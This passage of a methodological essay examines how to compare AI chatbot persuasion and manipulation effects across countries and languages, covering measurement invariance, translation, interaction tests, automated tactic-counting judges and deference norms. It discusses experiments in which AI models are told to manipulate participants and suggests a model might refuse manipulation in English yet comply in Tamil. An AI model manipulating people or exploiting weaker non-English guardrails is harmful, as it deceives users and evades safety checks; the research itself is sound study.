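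On average, the drugs lowered the log odds of a worse rating by 0.20. But the effect varied between symptoms with a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average. For a new symptom that could reasonably have been on the scale, the researchers' 95% prediction interval for the change in log odds ran from −0.58, a large benefit, to +0.17, a slight worsening. Allowing for uncertainty about the choice of items nearly doubled the standard error of the average effect, about as much as losing three quarters of the patients would.

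Six of the symptoms form a shorter scale that doctors also use on its own. The drugs had a much larger effect on those six (about −0.38) than on the other eleven (−0.11), so the same drug would look more effective in a trial that used the short scale. Part of the reason may be side effects such as insomnia, since a drug might relieve a patient's depression and still worsen the rating for sleep.

The policies, petitions and charities in a chatbot experiment are items in the same sense. Akbulut and colleagues had participants discuss three policies in each country: farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers in India, and public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid and facial recognition in the United States. If the AI's effect varies between policies as much as the drugs' effect varied between symptoms, three policies are too few to represent a country, and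 a different three might have reversed the countries' ranking.

Fu and Green (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*, show that if even one measure differs between two studies, they may find different effects when the true effect is the same. This is because common ways of combining outcomes give a score whose meaning depends on which measures it includes. They propose including at least one identical benchmark measure in every study and estimating how each of the other measures translates into it. A multi-country experiment could do this by adding one policy that makes sense in every country, as facial recognition did in Britain and the United States. Researchers would still have to show that the benchmark works the same way in each country.

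Effects that vary across items can also create a false difference between groups. In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues made a treatment work equally well for everyone but gave it larger or smaller effects on the items that people endorsed most often. A standard analysis then wrongly found that the treatment's effect depended on people's starting level. Comparing countries could produce the same error. Suppose an AI makes people readier to sign petitions but no readier to donate, and has the same effect on signing everywhere. In a country where nearly everyone already signs, the total number of actions can hardly rise, so the AI will look weaker there. Analysing each action separately avoids the problem. Correcting for it made little difference in the antidepressant data, so the error is worth checking for but may often be small.

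### Testing whether the AI's effect differs

None of these refinements helps if the analysis never estimates the AI's effect in each country. The country comparisons by Akbulut and colleagues combined the AI groups with the control group. They explain that participants were spread about equally across the conditions, but an equal mix does not solve the problem, as some invented figures show. Two thirds of the people in each country talk to the AI:

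| Country | Signed after the cards | Signed after the AI | Signed overall | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 25% | 20% | +15 points |
| Q | 20% | 20% | 20% | None |
| R | 30% | 30% | 30% | None |

A test on the combined figures would show a difference between Q and R, although the AI had no effect in either country, and would miss the difference between P and Q, where the AI's effects were completely different.

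The right test is for an interaction between country and condition. For India and Britain, the model would be:

log odds of signing = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × India + *β*₃ × AI × India

Here AI is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for people who read the cards, and India is 1 for Indian participants and 0 for British ones. *β*₂ is the difference between the two control groups, including any difference in general readiness to sign. *β*₃ is the difference in the AI's effect between the two countries. *e* to the power *β*₃ is the odds ratio in India divided by the odds ratio in Britain, so a value of 1 means no difference.

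To show that an AI's effect differs between countries, a study has to test the difference itself, not just whether the effect is significant in each country. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment on how people in the US and UK judge political messages. People were less willing to take part when a message aimed to persuade them than when it aimed to inform them. When an AI delivered the message, this penalty shrank by 0.40 points in the UK (*p* = 0.025) and by 0.25 points in the US (*p* = 0.202), so only the UK change was statistically significant. The paper describes the pattern of results as considerably different in the two countries. But the two estimates differ by only 0.15, and their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.26 for that difference, so there is no real evidence that the countries differ on this outcome.

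The results published by Akbulut and colleagues don't permit an interaction test, which needs outcomes broken down by both country and condition. Their tables give counts for each condition with the countries combined, and a chart gives frequencies for each country with the conditions combined. The paper states an aim to release the data publicly. The accompanying announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), says that Google DeepMind is releasing all the materials needed to run such studies, but it does not mention participants' responses, and no public dataset appears to have followed. The company could make the test possible without releasing individual records by publishing a table of counts by country and condition for each outcome, which would identify nobody.

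Even with those counts, the test could detect only large differences. The policy experiments had 1,217 British and 1,024 Indian participants. With the two versions of the AI combined, and assuming similar rates of signing in both countries, the test would reliably detect a difference only if one country's odds ratio for signing were at least about 1.7 times the other's. For donations, it would have to be about 2.1 times. The odds ratios for all countries combined were between 1.25 and 1.34 for both outcomes, so the test would probably miss a difference even if the AI's effect on the log-odds were twice as large in one country as in the other.

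Even a significant interaction depends on the scale. In the earlier example, where the AI raised support by 0.3 standard deviations everywhere, researchers with enough participants would find an interaction between the 10% and 50% countries if they analyzed percentage points, but not if they analyzed the underlying shift. They should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

### Different comparison groups

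Differences between control groups can also make the AI's effect look different. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the same kind of AI persuader with several alternatives, and its advantage depended heavily on the choice:

| Compared with | Extra movement from the AI, in points |
|---|---|
| A neutral chat | about 12.9 |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who won a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
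| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

If a study in one country had compared the AI with a neutral chat and a study in another had compared it with ordinary people, the AI would have seemed over 50% more effective in the first country even if the two populations did not differ.

The same type of control may not be equally strong in every country. Akbulut and colleagues wrote different flip cards for India in the policy and finance experiments. For the safer of two investment funds, Indian participants read that it held trusted names like Tata and HDFC, and that such companies had historically earned more than a fixed bank deposit. The British and American cards for the equivalent fund mentioned big banks and supermarkets without naming any. Familiar names may well have made the Indian cards more convincing.

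A modest difference of this kind could change the results substantially. If the manipulative AI matched its overall finance figure of 49% in India, but the cards there strengthened the beliefs of 30% of readers instead of 17%, the Indian odds ratio would be about 2.2, less than half the combined figure of 4.76. The gap between the finance and health cards shows that cards can vary this much. Akbulut and colleagues did not publish the equivalent comparison between countries.

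A neutral conversation is easier to keep the same across countries, but it makes demand effects worse, because only the AI group can tell which answer the researchers might want. One-sided cards give both groups a similar hint, so some of the effect of politeness cancels out when the groups are compared. Including both kinds of control group in every country would let researchers measure how persuasive the cards were and how much the AI added to them. A study that already has three groups would need about a third more people to do this.

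## Translation, local adaptation and the language of the conversation

Moving an experiment to a country with another language changes the questions people answer, the language the AI argues in, and usually the task. The statistical tests described so far are designed to find faults in the questions. They can't detect whether a chatbot argues less well in Hindi than in English, and they provide little information about a task that researchers have rewritten for local readers.

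### Translating the questions

Researchers traditionally check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One translator puts the questions into the new language, a second translator who hasn't seen the original puts them back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches obvious mistakes and gives researchers who don't speak the language a rough idea of what participants will read.

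Back-translation can miss a change that matters. The psychometrician Ronald Hambleton described a question from an international school test about where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. Swedish pupils found it surprisingly easy because the Swedish term for webbed feet literally means "swimming feet", which gives away the answer (in the sea). Back-translation would probably not have revealed the problem, since a competent translator would turn the Swedish term back into "webbed feet".

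Large projects such as the European Social Survey use team translation instead. Two translators work independently, then go through their versions with a reviewer who knows how surveys work. At that meeting, a Swedish speaker could have pointed out that the bird question gave away its answer. Someone then settles any remaining disagreements, and the team tests the translation on a few people and records its decisions.

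The 18 guidelines in the International Test Commission's *Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests* (2017) cover more than wording. The Commission, which promotes good practice in testing, asks researchers to check that the concept makes sense in the new population before adapting a test, and to provide statistical evidence afterwards that the items work in the same way. Tests of invariance and differential item functioning provide that evidence.

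Even a faithfully translated question can bring different things to mind in different cultures, and a better translation would not remove that difference. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews about what it means to be satisfied with one's life. German participants focused on basic needs, such as having a place to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions, such as a high income.

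A question asking people to rate a policy from 0 to 100 is relatively easy to translate, but one asking whether they felt manipulated is harder. If the nearest word to "manipulated" in another language is a harsher accusation than it is in English, speakers of that language may answer "no" more often after the same conversation.

### Local versions of the task

Akbulut and colleagues adapted their tasks to each country so that they would be realistic. Indians discussed Indian policies, for example, while Britons discussed tax breaks for private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The finance task looked the same everywhere, but the numbers differed:

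| | US and UK | India |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fund, good or bad year | +8% or −2% | +12% or −5% |
| Riskier fund, good or bad year | +25% or −25%, or more | +30% or −30%, or more |
| Imaginary sum to divide between the funds | $1,000 or £1,000 | ₹100,000 |
| Sum used to illustrate the returns | $1,000 or £1,000 | ₹1,000 |
| Loss on the bonus, according to the instructions | Half | "Part or all" |
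| Loss on the bonus, according to the payout table | Half | Half |

The difference in returns may not have affected the first decision much. If good and bad years are equally likely, the stable fund gains an average of 3% a year in the US and UK version and 3.5% in the Indian version, while the riskier fund breaks even in both.

They matter more for the bonus. Participants who staked it would get back double if their chosen mix of funds rose by more than 5%, half if it fell by more than 5%, and the same amount otherwise. An American with everything in the stable fund could expect to lose 2% in a bad year, so the bonus looked safe. An Indian with the same mix could expect to lose around 5%, right at the limit. If both funds had a bad year together, an American would need at least 87% in the stable fund to keep the whole bonus, and an Indian would need 100%.

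Participants in India therefore had more reason to keep the money than equally cautious participants elsewhere, even without the warning that they could lose all of it. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a three-question quiz to check that they understood the bonus, but none of the questions was about a loss, so the quiz would not have corrected anyone the warning misled.

The control group's policy cards also differed, with the Indian ones generally longer and more detailed. The six cards supporting farm subsidy reform in India run to about 310 words, and the six supporting facial recognition in Britain to about 140. If longer cards persuade better, the AI's effect in India would look smaller.

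Using identical tasks would avoid these differences but create others. Few Indians have an opinion on whether the US government should fund public broadcasting, and people without a settled opinion are easier to sway, as the Massachusetts ballot experiment suggested. An identical task could therefore make Indians look more susceptible only because it was about another country's policy.

The health experiments come closest to using the same task in every country. Akbulut and colleagues list one set of supplements and reviews, with no separate Indian version. Yet the Indian results differed significantly from the British and American ones on all four outcomes. As in the policy experiments, Indian participants made more commitments but showed less strengthening of beliefs. Rewriting the materials for India is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

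Even with identical wording, the task can differ between countries. One of the supplements is a plant-based remedy that people have supposedly used for thousands of years. That description may be more persuasive in India, where Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine that relies heavily on herbs, is widely practised.

A reasonable compromise is to match local tasks on the things that affect persuasion. Before the experiment, researchers could ask people in each country how familiar they are with a range of policies, how important they find each one and how strongly they feel about it. They could then choose local policies that drew similar answers, and write cards of similar length. Numbers such as fund returns need less adaptation and could be the same everywhere.

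### The language of the Indian experiments

Akbulut and colleagues don't state which language their Indian participants used. Every card, petition and instruction in the appendix is in English, including the Indian ones. The text also explains the Hindi names of fictitious Indian organisations in English, as in "Kisan Suraksha Manch (Farmer Security Forum)", which would be unnecessary if it were meant to be translated into Hindi. The participants therefore probably read the materials and talked to the AI in English.

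If the Indian participants took part in English, mistranslation can't explain their results. But the sample would represent only Indians who are comfortable reading English, and only about a tenth of the population reported speaking it in the 2011 census. Some participants would also have been arguing about farm subsidies in a second or third language, which may affect how closely people follow an argument and how readily they push back.

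If participants used Hindi or another Indian language instead, the appendix doesn't show what they read, and other researchers can't check the translation. One sentence in the paper would be enough to state which language they used. King presents the materials as a toolkit for other researchers, who will need this information before they compare their own results with the Indian ones.

### When the AI argues in another language

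In a drug trial, a tablet contains the same dose in every country. A chatbot has no fixed dose, because its arguments depend on how well it handles the language. The measured effect on a rating can be written as

effect = *λ* × *s* × *d*

where *λ* is the loading of the rating scale, *d* is the strength of the AI's case in that language, and *s* is how far a case of a given strength shifts people's attitudes. Only *s* is susceptibility.

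Suppose the AI makes eight good arguments per conversation in English and five in another language, and each argument shifts attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations in both countries. On a measure with a loading of 10, the effects are 8 points and 5 points, although the two populations are equally susceptible. Subtracting the control group's scores doesn't remove this difference, because the control group never talks to the AI. Comparing effects on different outcomes doesn't reveal its cause either. If an action score has a loading of 4, the effects on it are 3.2 and 2.0 points. The ratio is then 0.40 in both countries, which correctly suggests that the measures work but doesn't show that the treatment differs.

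A chatbot's weaknesses in Hindi are relevant to measuring how much it sways Hindi speakers today, but they are misleading in a measure of how susceptible those speakers are. People protected mainly by a chatbot's poor grammar could lose that protection if the next model writes better.

The gap in a model's performance between languages depends on how researchers measure it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, note that GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a broad knowledge test in English and 84% in Spanish. They also cite a study in which Llama-2-7b, a small open model from 2023, correctly defined 42 of 100 Spanish words but used only three correctly in context. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the gap in Spanish has probably narrowed. Still, a model that does well on exams in a language may not be able to choose the right tone for a persuasive appeal.

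Biswas and colleagues also tested persuasion in English and Spanish. In their first experiment, people used an AI writing assistant to write one advertisement in each language for the World Wildlife Fund. In the second, other people read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Writers who had used the Spanish assistant first relied less on the English one afterwards, but this did not affect how persuasive the advertisements were, and donations were similar across conditions.

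Among Spanish-speaking women, those who thought an AI had written the advertisement gave substantially less and were much more likely to give nothing. Differences in the other groups were in the same direction but small and not statistically significant. Because the English and Spanish readers came from different populations, the result could reflect culture as easily as language. It could also be chance, since it appeared in one of several subgroups. The experiment used written advertisements, so it offers only indirect evidence about conversations.

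Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, studied AI persuasion in an experiment with 200 people conducted entirely in Hebrew. Participants either read a paragraph about a controversial policy or discussed one on Telegram, with an AI or a human as the persuader. Opinions shifted significantly in every condition, and by similar amounts for AI and human persuaders.

This result doesn't show that AI is less persuasive in Hebrew, although AI beat even elite debaters in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The models, topics and human opponents all differed, and the Hebrew study spread 200 people over several conditions, so a moderate advantage for the AI could easily have gone undetected.

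The design is still useful because native speakers provide a local baseline for the AI. If a study in each country reports the AI's effect as a multiple of the human effect, the loading cancels out, and so does any general openness to argument. A lower multiple in one language would then suggest that the AI argues less well in that language, as long as the human persuaders are equally skilled in each country.

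Language may also affect whether a model complies with instructions to manipulate people. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), safety training rarely takes place outside English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of more than 7,000 languages. The brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, but if the same is true of manipulation, a model might refuse to frighten someone in English but do it in Tamil. If guardrails made the AI less effective in the health experiments, as Akbulut and colleagues suspected, weaker guardrails in another language could make the same model more effective, even if it used that language less well.

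Developers have reason to check before release whether manipulation results hold across languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier version of the manipulation experiment with 610 participants, all based in the UK. The company also tests its models' general abilities in several languages, but those tests don't measure whether a model can change someone's mind.

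### Counting manipulative tactics automatically

Researchers could compare a model's behaviour across languages by counting its manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to count them and charted the distribution of tactics by country and condition. Comparing the countries assumes that the AI judge works equally well on conversations from each.

One of three tests of the judge used clear examples labelled by two to five academic experts. The judge's accuracy on these was 95%. It found 94% of the tactics, and 93% of the replies it flagged contained one.

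The second test used borderline replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge agreed with two human raters only 57% of the time. This set was deliberately hard and contained no obvious negatives, so the figure understates how well the judge does on ordinary conversations. But borderline replies are where a different language or culture is most likely to change the judge's decision.

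In the third test, experts labelled a small number of the borderline replies. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge comes closer to expert opinion than laypeople do. That may be so, but 0.15 is still very low. If experts and laypeople who share a language can't agree on what counts as a guilt trip, it isn't clear what a judge in another language should match.

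The judge's errors can create a difference between languages where none exists. Suppose a model uses manipulative tactics in 7.4% of its replies in every language:

| Judge's performance | Tactics it catches | Clean replies it flags | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 2% | 8.8% |
| Another language, more misses | 70% | 2% | 7.0% |
| Another language, more false alarms | 94% | 7% | 13.4% |

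The first row is realistic. The judge found 94% of tactics in the easy test and flagged 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was only helping someone decide. The 8.8% rate comes from the policy experiments in which the model was not told to manipulate. The other rows are invented. Because most replies contain no manipulation, a small rise in false alarms distorts the result more than a large rise in misses.

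False alarms could increase for cultural as well as linguistic reasons. The definition of social conformity pressure includes pressing someone to follow the norms of society at large. Where advisers routinely mention duty to one's family, the judge might flag a remark that local people consider ordinary advice, or local experts might disagree with experts elsewhere about what counts as pressure.

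Akbulut and colleagues applied the judge only to the policy conversations, because they had validated it only on that subject. A change of language is a bigger step than a change of subject, so the judge also needs a new validation for each language. Bilingual experts could label a set of conversations in each language, and researchers could also translate the same conversations and run the judge on both versions. If it flagged a reply in Hindi but not in English, either the judge or the translation would be wrong, and the bilingual experts could work out which.

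### Separating language from country

Comparing English speakers in Britain with Polish speakers in Poland can't show whether a difference comes from the language or the country. Comparing two languages within one country gets closer. Swami and colleagues did this as part of a study of the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire, with 56,968 people in 65 countries. In six of the countries, people answered in more than one language:

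| Country | Languages | Participants | Average age | Women | Highest level passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | English / French | 336 / 806 | 25 / 38 | 83% / 88% | Configural |
| China | Cantonese / English / Mandarin | 409 / 349 / 1,231 | 21 / 22 / 35 | 58% / 65% / 69% | Metric |
| Iceland | English / Icelandic | 1,149 / 432 | 39 / 55 | 50% / 54% | Metric |
| India | Hindi / Tamil | 1,664 / 376 | 32 / 37 | 45% / 52% | Metric |
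| Philippines | English / Tagalog | 350 / 504 | 25 / 37 | 0% / 73% | Configural |
| UAE | Arabic / English | 204 / 904 | 26 / 28 | 73% / 36% | Metric |

The five questions reflected a single factor in every language. Canada, China and India came close to scalar invariance, but none of the six countries reached it, so average life satisfaction is not strictly comparable even between Hindi and Tamil speakers in India. The Tamil version was also the least reliable of the study's 40 language versions, with a reliability of 0.63 against a median of 0.86. In an experiment, lower reliability would shrink a standardised treatment effect.

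Language may not be the cause, because participants were not randomly assigned to a language. In the Philippines, the English-speaking sample had no women, while the Tagalog sample was mostly women. In Canada and the UAE, English speakers answered on a five-point scale and everyone else on a seven-point one because of an administrative mistake.

Some of these differences probably had little effect, because in the full dataset the scale reached scalar invariance between men and women, between age groups, and between the five-point and seven-point versions. Language remains a plausible cause, but so does anything else that separates the groups. For instance, Hindi and Tamil speakers mostly live in different parts of India, and English speakers in Iceland may well be immigrants.

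Researchers could remove these doubts by recruiting Indians fluent in both English and Hindi and randomly assigning each person to talk to the AI in one of the two languages. Everyone would answer the questions in English. Both groups would contain the same kinds of people and use the same scale, so a difference in their final ratings would have to come from the language of the conversation. This comparison doesn't need a control group. About 390 people per language would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five.

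If the questions changed language along with the conversation, each language would need its own control group, because the questions might have different intercepts in different languages. The same precision would then require about 3,100 people. Adjusting for people's initial ratings would reduce both sample sizes.

A difference between the conversations could still have two causes. The AI may argue less well in Hindi, or people may respond differently to being addressed in Hindi. To find out which, researchers could give two more groups the same written arguments, carefully translated, with one group reading them in English and the other in Hindi. If the written arguments worked equally well in both languages but the AI did not, the more likely explanation would be that the AI argues less well in Hindi.

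The main weakness of this design is that it includes only bilingual people. In India, they are likely to be better educated than people who speak only Hindi, and they may have more experience with chatbots. The result would show how much the language of a conversation matters to bilingual people. It might matter more to people who speak only one language, because they can't check the AI's claims in another.

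## Deference, courtesy and habits of answering

Suppose people in one country agree with a chatbot more often than people in another, and that country also has a strong norm of deferring to experts. The norm may make people more likely to believe a confident adviser, in which case the gap between the countries is a real difference in susceptibility. But it may only make people feel rude contradicting an adviser, so that they report agreement they don't hold and the gap is a measurement error. Either explanation could produce the same agreement ratings after the conversation.

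### Giving in to a group

In the early 1950s, Solomon Asch devised the best-known experiment on how readily people go along with others. A participant sits in a group whose other members are secretly working for the researcher. Everyone says which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The correct choice is obvious, but on most rounds the others all give the same wrong answer. In Asch's main study, participants went along with them on 37% of those rounds.

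Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this type, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time. Bond and Smith compared the results with national scores for individualism, which is roughly how far people put their own goals ahead of those of their family or group. People conformed more in less individualist countries, on scores from each of three surveys of values. On the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scale, which runs from 0 to about 100, a score 50 points lower went with about 0.35 standard deviations more conformity. This estimate adjusts for differences in procedure, group size, date and the share of women.

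There is less evidence about differences between countries than the total number of experiments suggests, because 97 were done in the United States and ten countries supplied only one each. Results also varied within countries. One Japanese study found less conformity than comparable American work, while another found far more in groups of friends than in groups of strangers. A tendency to go along with one's own group may not extend to a chatbot, which is neither a friend nor a fellow student.

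These experiments may also mostly measure politeness. Participants can see the right answer, and many psychologists think those who go along with the group privately keep their own view. Bond and Smith suggest that where people value harmony, "tactfulness" might be a fairer name than conformity. If so, the cultural difference is better evidence of polite agreement than of persuadability. However, participants conformed about as much when the group could not see their answers, which fits this explanation less well. Only 14 experiments hid answers from the group, too few to show whether privacy matters more in some cultures than in others.

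Differences in how hard people found the task are unlikely to explain the overall pattern in Bond and Smith's results. Most of the experiments outside the US had control groups who judged the lines without any pressure, and these people made almost no mistakes, except in Zaire, where they got 15% wrong.

### Obeying an authority and agreeing to a request

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments measure something closer to deference to experts. In the 1960s, he had a researcher instruct participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and in the first published version 65% continued to the highest level. Thomas Blass reviewed the replications in 2012 and found average obedience of about 61% in American studies and 66% elsewhere. Individual studies ranged from 28% in Australia to 85% in West Germany, but their procedures also differed. Australia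 and the United States have almost the same individualism score, so individualism can't explain why the Australian figure was so low.

Obedience is an act, so the way people habitually answer questionnaires can't produce it. But obedience doesn't show belief, since many of Milgram's participants objected aloud and still kept following instructions.

In 1999, Robert Cialdini and colleagues compared how students in the United States and Poland responded to a request to take part in an unpaid marketing survey. Some students considered how often they had agreed to such requests, and others how often their peers had. Their own history influenced the Americans more than the Poles, while their peers' history influenced the Poles more. A chatbot that stresses how many people support a policy might therefore work better in Poland, and one that reminds users of their own past statements might work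 better in the United States. Which country looks more susceptible could depend on which tactics researchers test. However, the students only said whether they would take part, so some of the difference could reflect what they felt they ought to say.

### Deference to AI

There is less evidence on deference to AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that people in Asian countries are more likely to see AI as good for society, and that some studies there have found that people tend to overestimate what it can do. It also cites a study in which sex, age and education were strongly related to attitudes towards AI, while national culture was secondary.

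Attitudes may not predict behaviour. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an experiment in which Japanese and American participants edited AI-written drafts of work emails. Some drafts were direct, and others were indirect, leaving more unsaid, a style more typical of Japan. Japanese participants kept about 90% of the text in the indirect drafts and 87% in the direct ones. Americans kept about 94% of both. Japanese participants therefore kept less of the text than Americans, contrary to the stereotype of Japanese deference, although the researchers tested differences only within each group, not between them. People may also keep a draft because they are in a hurry.

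The clearest gap between trust and persuasion comes from *The persuasive power of large language models*, in which GPT-4o posed as an American or a Chinese model. In April 2026, 403 Americans rated their agreement with a statement, either that national security requires some government surveillance or that social media makes people stupid. Each participant read about "DiscoveryAI" from the US or "ZhengheAI" from China, rated their trust in it, and debated it for three rounds. The model always argued against the participant's view.

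On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the AI's side, the average rating rose from 25.4 to 35.8. The label made no detectable difference to this shift, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations. Before the conversation, people had rated the supposedly Chinese model as less honest and well-meaning, by 0.26 standard deviations, but equally competent. Trust ratings alone might therefore have led researchers to expect Americans to resist the Chinese model more than they did.

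The study had no group that chatted without persuasion, so some of the 10-point rise may be due to politeness or chance. Everyone started on the side opposite the AI, so a careless second answer would on average land closer to the AI's side. Neither problem should affect the comparison between labels much. But the participants all lived in the US, and Chinese users might respond differently to an American model.

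Researchers could adapt this design to test deference directly. In each country, they could tell half the participants that a panel of leading professors had approved the chatbot and the other half that students had built it. If people in one country defer more to experts, what they are told should make a larger difference there. A larger difference would show that deference was involved, but not whether it had changed people's beliefs or only their answers.

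### Explaining individuals with national scores

Hofstede scored countries on collectivism and "power distance" (how far people accept inequalities of power) using surveys of one multinational company's employees from 1967 to 1973. These scores may not describe people who do small online tasks in 2026, so they may not explain why such people behave differently in different countries.

A more basic problem is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from a relationship between groups. In 1950, William Robinson illustrated it with the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), yet immigrants were slightly more likely than other people to be illiterate (0.12), because they tended to settle in states where literacy was higher. Similarly, average conformity could be higher in collectivist countries even if the more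 collectivist people in each country conformed no more than their neighbours.

Bond and Smith related national scores to national levels of conformity, which is a legitimate comparison between groups. It would be a fallacy to use their result to explain why a particular Indian participant signed a petition. Even at the national level, the choice of score matters. Power distance, the obvious candidate for explaining deference, did not significantly predict conformity, as Bond and Smith had expected. But another measure of hierarchy did, with people conforming more where status depended less on personal achievement.

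When a study covers only a few countries, almost any national score can seem to explain its results. India differs from Britain and the United States in average income, average age and power distance, so comparing these three countries can't show which of those differences matters. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared ten countries and found a correlation of 0.52 between a country's cultural distance from the US and how humanlike people there found a chatbot, but even with that many countries it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.127).

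It is better to measure a trait such as deference in each participant than to infer it from nationality. Cialdini and colleagues measured students' individualism and found that it accounted for most of the difference between Poland and the United States. A researcher studying AI could ask people how much they defer to experts, as long as the questions work the same way in each country. Stereotypes are a poor guide to the answers. In the peer-influence study by Xiao and colleagues, for example, Chinese boys reported the most resistance to their peers.

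### Habits that look like agreement

A response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on what the question is about. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which psychologists call acquiescence, and some tend to choose the ends of a scale. In 2005, Timothy Johnson and colleagues compared both habits across 19 countries. Extreme answers were more common and acquiescence less common where power distance was high. Acquiescence was more common where individualism was low. A correlation between power distance and scores on a susceptibility questionnaire could therefore come from response styles rather than susceptibility.

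The standard defence against acquiescence is to word half the items in the opposite direction. For example, "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures" can be paired with "I rarely change my mind because an authority figure tells me to". Suppose someone's true position is 4 out of 7 on both, but a habit of agreeing adds a point to each answer, so they answer 5 and 5. Reversing the second answer gives 8 − 5 = 3, and the average of 5 and 3 is 4, their true position.

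However, reversed items can confuse people. The national-origin experiment also used a nine-item questionnaire on collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. The researchers dropped its single reversed item, which fitted poorly with the others. Balancing also does not correct for extreme answering, which stretches the whole scale in the same way as a higher loading.

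When the AI in a chatbot experiment argues for a policy with some people and against it with others, a habit of agreeing with any statement has little effect on the average movement towards the AI's side. People with this habit rate the policy too highly in both groups, so the errors roughly cancel. Courtesy towards the AI still biases the average, because a polite person agrees with whichever side the AI took.

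To test how much participants try to please them, researchers can hint at the behavior they expect. In 2018, Jonathan de Quidt and colleagues did this in 11 standard tasks and found that hints in opposite directions led to an average difference of only about 0.13 standard deviations. The next year, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson reported that telling people the hypothesis of a survey experiment made little difference to the results. These findings are reassuring, but most of the participants were American, and none had just talked to a persuasive chatbot. Running the same check in each country would show whether the wish to please is stronger in some than in others.

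### Drawing the possible causes

Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, argue that researchers may neglect invariance tests because a failed test doesn't reveal why it failed. They recommend drawing a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For a chatbot experiment, the diagram would have four main routes to a person's answer:

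| Route | Example | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| AI → attitude → answer | Someone trusts the AI's expertise and changes their mind | Susceptibility |
| AI → answer | Someone agrees with the AI to be polite | Measurement fault |
| Country → attitude → answer | People already supported the policy | Real difference in opinion |
| Country → answer | People tend to choose extreme ratings | Measurement fault |

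Subtracting the control group's ratings removes the effect of existing opinions and of any habit that adds the same amount to everyone's rating. It doesn't remove either of the two ways the AI can affect a rating. A norm of deference could strengthen either one, so a useful test has to change one without changing the other.

The diagram also gives researchers a reason to replace "country" with more specific causes, such as first language or experience with surveys. Sterner and colleagues show how to include these in a model that lets the measurement itself vary with them. If the difference in intercepts between India and Britain disappeared after accounting for first language, language would be a plausible cause. But the diagram depends on the researcher's assumptions, and if it leaves out an important cause, the model may attribute the difference to the wrong one. Researchers also can't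 tell from a single rating which route produced it.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes measure how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same fictional characters. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, tested the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Mexico had recently voted out its long-ruling party and China had no competitive national elections, yet Chinese respondents reported more say, by 0.67 standard deviations after accounting for age, sex and education.

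Participants then used the same scale to rate five characters who lacked clean drinking water. At one extreme, Alison supports an opposition candidate who is about to win and has promised to fix the problem. At the other, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". Because everyone read the same descriptions, differences in the ratings should show how people in each country use the scale. Chinese respondents counted much less influence as "a little say". Once the researchers corrected for this, China scored 0.36 standard deviations below Mexico. About 40% of Chinese respondents had rated their own say lower than Moses's.

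A comparison with a physical test also supports the method. Eye charts showed that people in a Chinese sample had considerably worse eyesight than people in a Slovak one. A standard analysis of their own reports found no difference, but an analysis that used the vignettes did.

The correction assumes that people rate themselves by the same standard they apply to the characters, and that everyone understands each character's situation in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful even in the original study. By one later count, only 8% of respondents ranked the characters without departing from the intended order. Some departures are unsurprising, because the model placed a few of the characters very close together, but the low figure suggests that many people did not read the stories as the researchers meant them.

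*Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National Incomparability of Survey Measures* has the more modest goal of using vignettes to find the countries where people use a scale differently from everyone else. Its main test uses surveys in nine European countries.

In a chatbot experiment, participants could read what a fictional person said after talking to an AI and rate that person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. This should reveal a habit of choosing extreme ratings. It would do little to detect courtesy, because someone who raises their own rating to please the AI has no reason to raise a stranger's. The fictional statements could also mislead, since "I will think about it" may sound like growing interest in one country and a polite refusal in another.

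### Raising the price of politeness

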